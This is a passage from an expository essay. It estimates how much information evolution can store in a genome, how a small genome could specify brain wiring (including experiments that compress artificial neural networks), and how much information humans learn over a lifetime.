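We can supply the missing definition by measuring how far selection has moved each position from a 50% chance of being good. In MacKay's model with 100 million bits and a large population, 1,000 generations raise the proportion of good bits from 50% to about 54%. By Shannon's formula, each position then holds about 0.0046 bits of information, so the whole genome holds about 460,000 bits, compared with the 1,000 that the one-bit rule would have allowed.

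Worden mainly objects to the assumption that fitness is a sum. Whether a protein folds properly depends on how its parts fit together, so flipping its letters one by one in any order won't steadily improve it from useless to perfect. The Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that cells use to release energy, fails if any one of its enzymes fails. In a brain, nerve cells of one type have to connect to the right other types. Fitness is therefore more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Worden adds that bad variants vastly outnumber good ones, so populations also have to wait for good ones to appear.

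These points are strong objections to the idea that recombination can quickly assemble a new mechanism that does nothing until it is complete, but they apply less to small adjustments to a mechanism that already works. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly linear for small changes, and multiplying many factors close to one has nearly the same effect as adding many small gains. Researchers also commonly find that variation in a trait comes from many genes with small effects. Recombination could plausibly help selection tune the growth of an existing brain region at much more than one bit per generation, even if it couldn't produce a new kind of circuit at that speed.

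Worden also sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new type once it exists. But his ten stages take 1,300 generations because they happen one after another. Ten improvements that were each useful on their own could spread at the same time in different families, and recombination would combine them. All ten might then take little more than 130 generations.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit and a principle known as "one mutation, one death" to calculate how much useful DNA a mammal can keep. A mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death and disappears, while one that gives each carrier a 0.01% risk of dying may spread to 10,000 animals before one of them dies of it. On average each harmful mutation causes about one death, so a DNA letter that matters little takes as much selection to maintain as one that matters a lot.

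In mammals, he reasoned, selection supplies about one bit per generation, which means that half the offspring die or fail to breed. This allows one death per survivor, enough to remove about one new harmful mutation from each genome. With 10⁻⁸ errors per letter, a genome reaches that number of mutations when it has 10⁸ letters that matter:

10⁸ letters × 2 bits = 2 × 10⁸ bits = 25 megabytes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that this confuses the number of bits that are selected with the number that do something. Even if a programmer could fix only K bits of a program, he argued, and most of the others arose at random or followed from earlier bits, nearly every bit in the finished program could still do something. Yudkowsky agreed that altering a copy of an existing gene can produce more bits of useful DNA than were selected. But he answered that selection must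 protect every useful letter from copying errors, however it arose. He concluded that the brain's "core learning algorithms" must fit into 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky's own simulation did not confirm the calculation. In it, each pair of parents had four children, genes mixed at random, and the fitter half of the population survived. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information a population could keep scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount. Under Yudkowsky's argument, the amount would only have doubled. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite his figure.

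A summary of the discussion on LessWrong, which now hosts the post, identifies the mistake. Although each mutation may cause one death, that death can remove many mutations at once, because the animals with the most harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If genomes carry an average of m harmful mutations and mating is random, the number varies between animals by about √m, so eliminating the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √m. The average stops growing when this reduction equals the number of new mutations each generation.

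If all three billion letters mattered, each copy of the genome would gain about 30 harmful mutations per generation. The number of wrong letters, m, would settle near 30² = 900, which is fewer than one in three million. If only offspring with no new mutations could survive, about one in e³⁰, or 10¹³, would survive.

The corrected calculation is also an idealisation, since it assumes that the least fit half always die and that accidents kill nobody. However, there is independent evidence against the 25-megabyte figure, because the constrained part of human DNA is around three times as large as the argument permits. Yudkowsky withdrew only the calculation. He still thought that some limit exists, because humans have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes and there is no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. Both observations suggest a limit, but neither gives its size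 in bytes.

### A bound that allows for chance

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, gave a definition of genetic information that covers these models. They compare two probability distributions for the outcome of evolution. The first, ψ, includes selection. The second, φ, describes what mutation and chance would produce without it. The information is the divergence between the two, summed over all possible outcomes:

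D = Σ ψ · log₂(ψ/φ)

If selection makes no difference, D is zero. If selection fixes n letters and leaves the others random, D is 2n bits. If selection only raises the chance of the better of two variants from 50% to 60%, that site holds about 0.03 bits, and a thousand such sites hold about 29. One can calculate D for the state of the whole population, for an individual's DNA or for an individual's phenotype. The population figure is at least as large as the DNA figure, which is at least as large as the phenotype figure, so an upper limit on the first also applies to the other two.

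They prove that a population's gain in one generation is at most

ΔD ≤ k · N · C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. C is the average cost of selection, which measures how unequally animals reproduce. If a genotype has frequency x and its carriers leave w times the average number of offspring, then

C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

Suppose a fraction P of the animals breed equally and the others do not breed at all. Then the breeders have w = 1/P, and C is log₂(1/P). This is exactly the simple rule, so the new bound is kN times the old one.

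The factor N appears because each birth is a separate draw of parents from the population, and selection can influence every draw. Strong selection wastes most of this influence. If only the one carrier of a new variant breeds, all N draws have the same result, and the population gains log₂ N bits at a selection cost of log₂ N, or one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection only slightly raises the chance that the variant will eventually take over, but its cost is so low that the gain can approach N bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden reached much tighter limits because both ignored chance.

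With 10,000 breeding individuals, a common estimate for our ancestors, a selection cost of one bit allows up to 20,000 bits per generation, or 650 megabytes over 260,000 generations. That is most of the genome's capacity. A cost of 0.03 bits still allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, Hledík and colleagues calculate, a million generations could add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. They consider this unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction could have undone earlier gains. But 600 bits per generation would raise the limit for the human line from 32 kilobytes to about 20 megabytes, so 32 kilobytes isn't an upper limit, though it may be a fair guess at what selection added.

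### How much a population can keep

Hledík and colleagues have no equally general bound for maintaining information. They calculate the result for a single site with two variants, then use simulations to check whether it holds for many sites.

When selection is strong enough to remove harmful mutations as soon as they arise, the site holds one bit. Mutations appear there Nμ times per generation, where μ is the mutation rate, and removing each one costs 1/(N ln 2). The total cost is μ/ln 2, so the information kept per unit of cost is

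D/C ≈ ln 2 / μ

Under weak selection, the better variant has an advantage s well below 1/N. The site then holds only about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, but the cost is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing one by the other gives N/μ, or more accurately

D/C ≈ N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ))

For N = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, strong selection maintains 69 million bits per unit of cost, or 8.7 megabytes. Weak selection maintains about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. Maintaining six billion bits by strong selection would require a cost of 87 bits per generation, and the population's fittest members would need at least 2⁸⁷ times the average number of offspring. The strong-selection limit therefore rules out a completely specified human genome. Under weak selection the cost would be only 0.006 bits per generation, so the weak-selection limit does not rule it out. But weakly selected sites hold only a fraction of a bit each, so three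 billion letters could not hold six billion bits this way.

Selection this weak falls below what geneticists call the drift barrier. Drift is the random change in a variant's frequency from one generation to the next, and it outweighs any fitness advantage much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, selection can't reliably remove a mutation that lowers fitness by less than about 0.01%. The geneticist Alexey Kondrashov pointed out in 1995 that large numbers of such mutations could threaten a population's survival.

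Hledík and colleagues answer that selection can still shift the odds slightly at each site, and that these shifts add up. They simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where the better variant at each site had an advantage of 0.4/N. The better variant was present about 67% of the time, so each site held only 0.088 bits, but the 1,000 sites together held 88. Maintaining this took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. When selection was strong, chance associations between sites interfered with it, and the population kept less information than independent sites would have. Without recombination, the population kept less information for any given amount of selection.

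Watkins had earlier found the same contrast in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, by treating breeding as a way to send messages. In his thought experiment, an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, breeds flies to encode a message in their DNA. Her colleague Bob catches one of the flies she releases, reads its genome and decodes the message. The capacity of this channel is the most information that selection can put into a single animal's genome.

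In Watkins's model, Alice breeds from the half of her flies that best match an ideal genome. To get exact copies of a short genome, she needs more than half of the offspring to be free of new errors, which limits her to ln 2/μ bits. With a long genome and asexual breeding, the capacity is on the order of ln N/μ. With sexual breeding, a very long genome and a population above 1/(4μ), it rises to about 0.11/μ². Wei Dai saw the same inverse-square pattern in his simulation. But when μ = 10⁻⁸, reaching this capacity takes more than 25 million animals. For a population of 10,000, Watkins's equations give about 0.46 N/μ, roughly half of what Hledík and colleagues found per unit of cost under weak selection.

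| Model | Formula for the limit | Size at μ = 10⁻⁸, N = 10,000 | Rules out 6 billion bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, one death per mutation (withdrawn) | 2/μ | 25 MB | Yes |
| Watkins, short genome | ln 2/μ | 8.7 MB | Yes |
| Hledík and colleagues, strong selection, cost of 1 | ln 2/μ | 8.7 MB | Yes |
| Watkins, long genome, sexual breeding | 0.46 N/μ | 57 GB | No |
| Hledík and colleagues, weak selection, cost of 1 | N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) | 125 GB | No |

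Information spread this thinly is useful only if something in the organism can combine it. A presentation published by CCC (2019), an American computing research body, raises the possibility that gene regulation and even an individual's mental development serve partly to decode this information.

### What follows for the brain

Worden applies his limit to brains. Animals have had complex brains for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If selection on the brain supplied a tenth of a bit per generation, no animal's brain design could contain more than about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. But he chose a tenth only as an illustration. The full one bit per generation would allow 12.5 megabytes, the same as Kimura's total. The bound that allows for chance is thousands of times looser.

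His relative claim is more robust. The human brain enlarged rapidly over about two million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have been evolving. From this Worden infers that the design specific to humans is at most a few percent of the whole. A higher rate of gain would increase both quantities, leaving their ratio unchanged, provided that selection on the brain did not speed up greatly in our ancestors. (He counts the two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. The number is closer to 90,000, but his ratio doesn't depend on it.)

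Worden also uses his limit to argue against a theory of language by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues. They proposed that a single event within the last 200,000 years gave humans "merge", an operation that builds sentences by repeatedly combining phrases. Worden supposes that merge required 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 2¹³ people, he puts the chance that one of them would acquire it by luck at 2⁻¹¹, or one in 2,000, and rejects the theory. This appears to be the chance in a single generation. If so, merge would be expected to arise about four times in 200,000 years, which is about 8,700 generations. A change of 40 bits would have been very unlikely even over that period.

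The limits that allow for both chance and recombination are no tighter than the length of the genome. So the case for a brain design of tens of megabytes or less has to rest on the DNA itself, above all on how little of it is constrained. Even this evidence is incomplete, because Hledík and colleagues think that DNA with no detectable selection could hold a considerable amount of information in total.

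The number of bits that selection maintains can also overstate how much information an engineer would have to supply. In the simulation with 1,000 sites, selection maintained 88 bits in a trait defined as the number of good variants. That number has only 1,001 possible values, so ten bits are enough to specify any of them. An engineer who knew the right value could set it directly, while evolution had to keep hundreds of separate sites in a combination that would almost never arise by chance.

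## How a small genome specifies a large brain

A functional genome of less than 100 megabytes is tiny compared with a list of the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how long such a list would be. He took the human brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out the neuron at the receiving end of a synapse takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so the list would need

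10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

One copy of the human genome holds about 6.2 × 10⁹ bits. The list is about 600,000 times as long, and more than five million times as long as the 83 megabytes of DNA that the Zoonomia project found to be constrained. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and mice have it too. In *Constructive connectomics*, Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) estimated that the list for a mouse brain takes up at least 10 terabytes, which is at least 10,000 times the capacity of the mouse's genome.

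The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has no such bottleneck. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would have 302² ≈ 91,000 entries and take up about 11 kilobytes. The worm's genome holds 25 megabytes, enough to store the table two thousand times, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has 300 million times as many neurons.

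Scientists have drawn different conclusions from the gap between the human genome and the human brain. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* cites Chaitin's result that a program's output cannot be more complex than the program and its data, and concludes that the brain must be many orders of magnitude simpler than the files that neuroscientists plan to fill with its connections. *Lost in translation* infers instead that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

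Random molecular events affect a growing brain, so an exact description of one person's wiring would have to record all their results. The genome can't contain that information, but engineers wouldn't need it either if any typical outcome of the same growth process works about as well. The genome only has to specify what newborn brains have in common, apart from anything that the cell and its surroundings contribute.

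### Wiring rules

A short rule can specify any number of connections. Zador gives the example of a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which produces a grid. The rule is the same length for a hundred neurons as for a hundred billion. Zador admits that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting.

Molecules on cell surfaces make more selective rules possible. For example, a rule might connect neurons with one marker molecule only to neurons with another. If a neuron can have or lack each of ten markers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Thirty-seven markers would be enough to give every neuron in the human brain its own combination, although something would still have to determine which neuron gets which markers.

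Repeating a circuit reduces the information needed even further. A complete table of the connections among 1,000 neurons takes at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Ten million copies of that circuit would contain as many neurons as the human cortex, and stating the number of copies takes only 24 more bits. The copies would need connections to one another, and the real cortex is not this uniform, but neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists largely of variations on one basic circuit.

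Kerstjens and colleagues proposed a way for cells to get their markers without a list. When a cell divides, each daughter has roughly the same pattern of active genes as its parent, plus a small change:

daughter's pattern = parent's pattern + change

The daughters also tend to stay close together, so after many divisions the descendants of any early cell occupy one region of the brain and share a recognisable pattern. Within that region, the descendants of later cells occupy smaller regions. A neuron's pattern therefore gives its location at several scales, like a postal address with a country, a city and a street.

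A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, which has to grow towards its targets, sometimes across the whole brain. In this model, the tip of the axon first moves towards tissue that matches the pattern of the neuron's parent cell, then the pattern of an earlier ancestor, and so on until it reaches a branch of the cells' family tree that leads down to the target. The DNA doesn't have to store the route, because the route follows from the history of cell divisions.

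They tested the idea with measurements of the activity of about 2,000 genes in mouse brains, from the embryo to eight weeks after birth. They found the nested regions that the model predicts, and simulated axons could use the measured patterns to reach specific distant targets. This shows that the mechanism could work with real patterns of gene activity, but not that real axons use it.

It is harder to see how simple rules could produce specialised abilities. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out that a repeated circuit might help an animal see edges, but it wouldn't contain the knowledge a spider needs to build a web or a rat needs to fear the smell of a fox. They therefore tested whether a small set of rules could generate a network that performs a particular task without further training.

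### Compressing artificial networks

The experiments used two neural networks. A large one performed the task, and a much smaller one generated the large one's parameters. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros, which stood for the presence or absence of marker molecules. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks in a loop:

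1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's parameters from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's parameters with these predictions, and start again.

In the simplest test, which was to recognise handwritten digits, they went round the loop 500 times. They then measured how well the large network performed with the generated parameters alone, as a stand-in for an animal's abilities at birth. They describe the goal as minimising

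J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the error before learning, H is the amount of information in the genome and γ sets how much a larger genome counts against it. In practice they fixed the size of the small network and minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Performance before learning |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for an ordinary trained network) |
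| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for an ordinary trained network) |
| The video game BeamRider | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either set of images. For the digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small network had 1,973 at 322-fold compression. Shuffling the generated parameters reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the small network had captured how the connections were arranged, not just the typical range of their strengths.

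The researchers had hoped that compression would keep the most general features of a solution, but the results were mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random parameters. A network generated for the colour photographs did much better on photographs of house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original parameters cut training by the same amount, although the small networks had 92 times fewer parameters. The features that transferred were mostly in the early layers, which process the image first. When only the last two layers were transferred, the network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

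Compressed networks also made the cheetah run normally, whereas ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding along on its back. After the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network started badly but was much quicker than the uncompressed one to learn to run again. On the colour photographs, however, compression only gave the network a better starting point, and it then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

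These factors are far below the 600,000 or more that the human brain would require. Some of the saving also comes from the original networks being larger than necessary, since other methods can often remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss. But there is reason to expect larger networks to allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of possible connections while adding only one binary digit to each neuron's label. It is unclear whether wiring regular enough for a small network to generate can also perform a complex task. The experiments support this only for simple tasks.

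They also provide little evidence about how evolution could find the rules. The loop used the results of training to correct the artificial genome directly, as if an animal's learning could rewrite the DNA it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to tasks that require memory. In one, the network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, and likewise for the last three, and so on up to 40. Each time the researchers made the task harder, they added a module, a group of 20 to 80 neurons with the same internal wiring as the previous group. Only the connections from one module to the next could differ. The researchers either trained these connections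 directly or trained a small network to generate them.

Both methods solved the tasks, but they produced very different wiring. Directly trained connections had little in common from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.67 to 0.90 for the generated ones. Two to six simple patterns, added together, could reproduce the generated connections across modules with 90% fidelity, while the directly trained ones required more than 20. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also kept working better when the researchers added random errors to the connections.

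A small network can hardly generate anything except regular patterns, but the regular wiring it generated solved the same problems as the irregular wiring of the directly trained network. Someone who measured only the directly trained network would therefore greatly overestimate how much information the tasks required. We could make the same mistake with a map of every synapse in a brain. The tasks may have favoured regular wiring, however, since the test for odd numbers repeats the same operation at every step.

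### A compressed model, or a process that has to run

Biologists have compared the genome to a blueprint, a program and a recipe. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) think all three comparisons fall short. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but most DNA doesn't correspond to a particular part of the body. "Program" suggests explicit instructions in a fixed order. They prefer "recipe", because a cook can leave much of the work to chemistry, but find it too vague to base a theory on.

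Their alternative is a generative model, which they compare to a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. Its encoder compresses each training image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can produce images of new horses from new lists. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and the growth of the embryo is the decoder.

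This helps explain why the brain has no clear share of the genome. A latent variable usually affects many features of the image, and each feature depends on many variables. Some autoencoders still let a user change the age of a face without changing its expression by adjusting the right combination of variables. Breeders do something similar when they select for one trait, even though the genes involved also affect others.

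Unlike a trained autoencoder, which has a finished decoder, an embryo has to build its own. Its genes produce proteins that determine which genes the next generation of cells can use.

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger bases his account on this feedback. He says that each step of growth changes which parts of the genome can become active next, and that some steps are possible only once (quoted in TechTalks, *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, 2021). In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he concludes that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, and that there are no shortcuts.

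In a simple cellular automaton, for example, each square in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. Under one such rule, Rule 30, a single black square grows into a pattern so irregular that nobody has found a general way to predict its central column without computing the rows in between. The description is a few bytes long, but you can learn very little about the thousandth row just by reading it.

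Hiesinger therefore doesn't really disagree with Mitchell and Cheney about length. He is concerned with the work of decompression, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, he contrasts growth with deep learning, in which networks start with minimal information in their connections and get nearly all their abilities from training.

His claim that there are no shortcuts is plausible for predicting a human brain from human DNA, but less convincing for neural networks in general. The small networks of Shuvaev and colleagues calculate any connection directly from two labels, without simulating growth, so a short description doesn't always have to unfold step by step. More complex abilities may still require a growth process.

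### What the cell and its surroundings add

The size of the genome understates the inherited design if much of that design is in the egg or the womb.

Myers's 2010 attack on Kurzweil relied largely on this point. He argued that the genome doesn't contain the design of the brain, only a set of molecular tools and conditions for using them. The brain arises as huge numbers of cells interact with each other and their environment, and anyone starting from the DNA would have to simulate those interactions. Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only as a measure of size. In his view, the genome's size limits how complex the brain can be before learning, however complicated the route from DNA to brain.

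Kurzweil was right that a complicated path from genome to brain doesn't by itself add to the length of the design. The thousandth row of a cellular automaton results from a great many interactions, but the eight-bit rule and the starting row determine them all. Myers's objection affects the count only if something other than DNA supplies part of the design, as supporters of developmental systems theory believe. As Mitchell and Cheney describe the theory, the genome is one of several inherited resources, including the cell and its environment, and none of them has a privileged role.

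Much of brain development follows from physics, so the genome doesn't have to encode how proteins fold, how cells stick together or how membranes stretch. But the laws of physics were the same before brains existed, so they can't have become adapted to brains. Suppose that only one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally plausible wiring schemes would produce a working brain. The chance that physics happened to favour the right one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A decoder fixed in advance, such as physics, can supply general machinery, but it can't supply even 100 bits of specific, useful design except by extraordinary luck.

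Evolution never needed one particular scheme, and much of development probably evolved by using whichever schemes physics made easy. Where selection chose among those schemes, the choice was recorded in DNA, so the size of the genome already accounts for it. The underlying physics also has a short description, since the equations for atoms and electrons fit on a few pages.

The argument from luck doesn't apply to the egg, which evolved together with the genome. An egg contains proteins that start to read the DNA, and the DNA's packaging makes some genes accessible and others not. But Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed the production of those proteins and that packaging. A mother's genome is nearly the same as her child's, so a description that includes the human genome once covers most of the information needed to specify the egg and the womb.

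The remaining information is in the egg's starting state. In Smith's two models of the cell, listing the starting concentration of every chemical took about 20 kilobytes in one and 260 in the other. He didn't record where in the egg each chemical was, but even ten times his higher figure would be less than 3 megabytes.

A cloning experiment gives some independent evidence. In 2001 a cow gave birth to a gaur, a species of wild ox, after researchers put the nucleus of a gaur's skin cell into a cow's egg. The egg evidently didn't contain much of what makes the two species different. But cattle and gaurs are close relatives, so their eggs may well share some information that is not in the nucleus.

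Evolution can also move information out of the genome and into the surroundings. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) calls this developmental compression. If something else reliably provides a signal that a process in the embryo needs, the process no longer needs its own instructions for making it. Blood vessels, for example, grow in response to cells that need oxygen, so the genome doesn't have to specify the position of each vessel. The genome as a whole still accounts for these signals because they come from other cells in the same body, but it would not account for signals from outside the body.

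The brain's basic wiring seems to depend little on signals from outside. Kerstjens and colleagues say that in vertebrates it forms before birth, in near isolation from information about the outside world. Some complex behaviour also develops without suitable teachers. Zador describes deer mice that grew up with foster mothers of another species and still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Humans take in far more from their surroundings after birth, but this learned information isn't part of the inherited design.

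The egg and its surroundings might therefore add a few megabytes to an inherited design of tens of megabytes, though this is a rough judgement. Cells may pass on structures that nobody has thought to count, but these would change the order of magnitude only if they held hundreds of megabytes and copied them accurately from mother to child without using DNA.

Myers's objection is much stronger against the idea that anyone could read the design from DNA than against the idea that the design is short. A simulation based on the equations of physics would have to follow every atom in an embryo, which no computer could do. A practical simulation would need approximations of how thousands of proteins fold and what they bind to, and their description could be far longer than the equations. Engineers could avoid this problem by building something that learns like a brain without growing like one.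 The genome would then give them a reason to think that short instructions exist, but they would have to find those instructions some other way.

Biologists still cannot work out the wiring of even a very small nervous system, that of *C. elegans*, from its DNA. They published the wiring diagram in 1986 and the genome in 1998, and the genome has room for two thousand copies of the diagram.

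## How much of human intelligence is learned rather than inherited

The genome builds a newborn, and a newborn can't talk, count or cook. An adult who can has taken in information that was not in the DNA. A learning rule might be as short as "strengthen the connection between two neurons that fire together", but it can run for eighty years across 10¹⁴ synapses, and what it changes depends on what the person sees and does.

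Most attempts to measure from people's behaviour how much information they have learned give totals that would fit on a cheap memory stick. Critics of the small-genome argument tend to assume that the amount must be enormous.

### What people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) worked from memory experiments instead of anatomy. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often multiple-choice so that even a vague memory would raise their scores. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, to exclude what an intelligent person could guess. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by study time.

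The answer was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years with 16 waking hours a day, that makes

2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 billion bits ≈ 370 megabytes

Because people also forget, Landauer used measured rates of both intake and loss. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

Merkle thought the figure was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle. After L. Hunter challenged the estimate in 1988, Landauer replied that it covered how much people remember, not their underlying cognitive capacities. A test of which pictures someone has seen, for example, does not measure the ability to reason.

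### A language in 1.5 megabytes

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, took one large body of knowledge and counted its parts. For each part they estimated a learner's uncertainty before and after learning, using Shannon's entropy, and took the difference:

information learned = H(before) − H(after)

| What an English speaker knows | Best guess | How they counted it |
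|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 bits | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| The forms of words | 400,000 bits | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each |
| The meanings of words | 12 million bits | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits each |
| How common words are | 80,000 bits | 2 bits for each word |
| Grammar | 697 bits | The correct grouping of words in 111 textbook sentences |
| Total | 12.5 million bits | About 1.56 megabytes |

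Word meanings account for nearly all of the total and are also its least certain part. They treated each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows its possible meanings from the whole space, of width R, to a region of width r. They estimated the two widths from a database of related nouns and settled on one bit per dimension. Their formula seems to contain an error, because it gives ½ log₂(R/r) bits per dimension, whereas the entropy of a bell curve gives log₂(R/r). Correcting it would double the total to about 3 megabytes, still within their range of 0.1 to 5 megabytes.

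The web page *How much information is in a language?* calls the question worthwhile but the assumptions unconvincing, and points out that everything in a language except word meanings comes to less than 62 kilobytes. Three hundred yes-or-no answers could distinguish "dog" from every other word, but most people know more about dogs than those answers would contain.

The grammar figure is tiny because the words in a sentence can be grouped in few ways. Three words can form a nested structure in two ways, so specifying one takes one bit. Eleven words can do so in 16,796 ways, which takes about 14 bits. But this estimate presupposes that the child already assumes sentences have nested structure, and someone who believes in innate grammar could say that this assumption is innate. Mollica and Piantadosi conclude that any inborn help specific to language would be most useful for learning what words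 mean.

Their best guess implies about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years, or 0.03 bits per waking second. This is about a sixtieth of Landauer's rate.

### A lifetime at ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people take in or act on information. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or 18 per second. A man who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second. Most of the figures lie between 5 and 20 bits per second, although reading, speech and object recognition reach 30 to 50.

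Ten bits per second for 100 years without sleep gives

10 bits × 3.16 billion seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.9 gigabytes

A more ordinary life of 80 years, awake for 16 hours a day, gives 2.1 gigabytes. Both totals assume people never forget anything. Landauer's rate is five times lower partly because he measured what ordinary people still knew later, while a typist may remember nothing of what she typed.

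The senses take in far more, with the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye alone having a capacity of 1.6 gigabits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. If the brain learned from all that input without the person noticing, the lifetime total would be much too low. In reply, they point to an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, who saw edge orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister argue that even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits, since the same adjustment applies everywhere in the visual field.

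That works for the angles of edges, but it is a weak basis for a claim about all unconscious learning. Recognising a friend from behind in poor light must depend on more than a few summary statistics. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the measure covers only choices that change the outcome of a task. For someone turning a Rubik's cube, it includes the choice of which face to turn but not the coordination of fingers, muscles and touch. A lifetime total calculated from this rate therefore leaves out much of what people learn about using their bodies.

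Anatomical measurements give a much higher upper limit. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used an electron microscope to find places in brain tissue where one axon formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses in each pair had the same history of signals and were almost the same size. Differences in size between other synapses are therefore unlikely to be noise, and each synapse could hold nearly five bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse. At five bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 60 terabytes, which Zheng and Meister round to 50.

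*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that only an observer who could inspect every synapse directly could read out that much. A working network has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, so it can safely store less. Zheng and Meister suggest that the spare capacity leaves room for redundancy and inefficient learning rules. Landauer speculated that people need a large surplus to retrieve facts flexibly. Lifelong memories may not be stored in synapses at all. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) notes that most of the spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, last only about two weeks. Cook speculates that gene activity in the cell nucleus stores long-term memories instead.

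| Quantity | Size | Relative to constrained DNA (83 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| One language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.56 MB | 0.02 times |
| Everything an adult remembers (Landauer) | 125 MB | 1.5 times |
| 80 waking years at 10 bits per second | 2.1 GB | 25 times |
| 100 sleepless years at 10 bits per second | 3.9 GB | 47 times |
| All synapses at 5 bits each | 60 TB | About 700,000 times |

On Landauer's estimate, an adult remembers only slightly more information than the constrained part of the genome can hold. The difference is larger for the brain's share of the genome, which might be 8 to 70 megabytes. The two upper limits at 10 bits per second allow learned information to be tens of times larger than the constrained genome. Anyone who thinks it is thousands of times larger has to explain how people take in that much information without it affecting what they can be shown to know.

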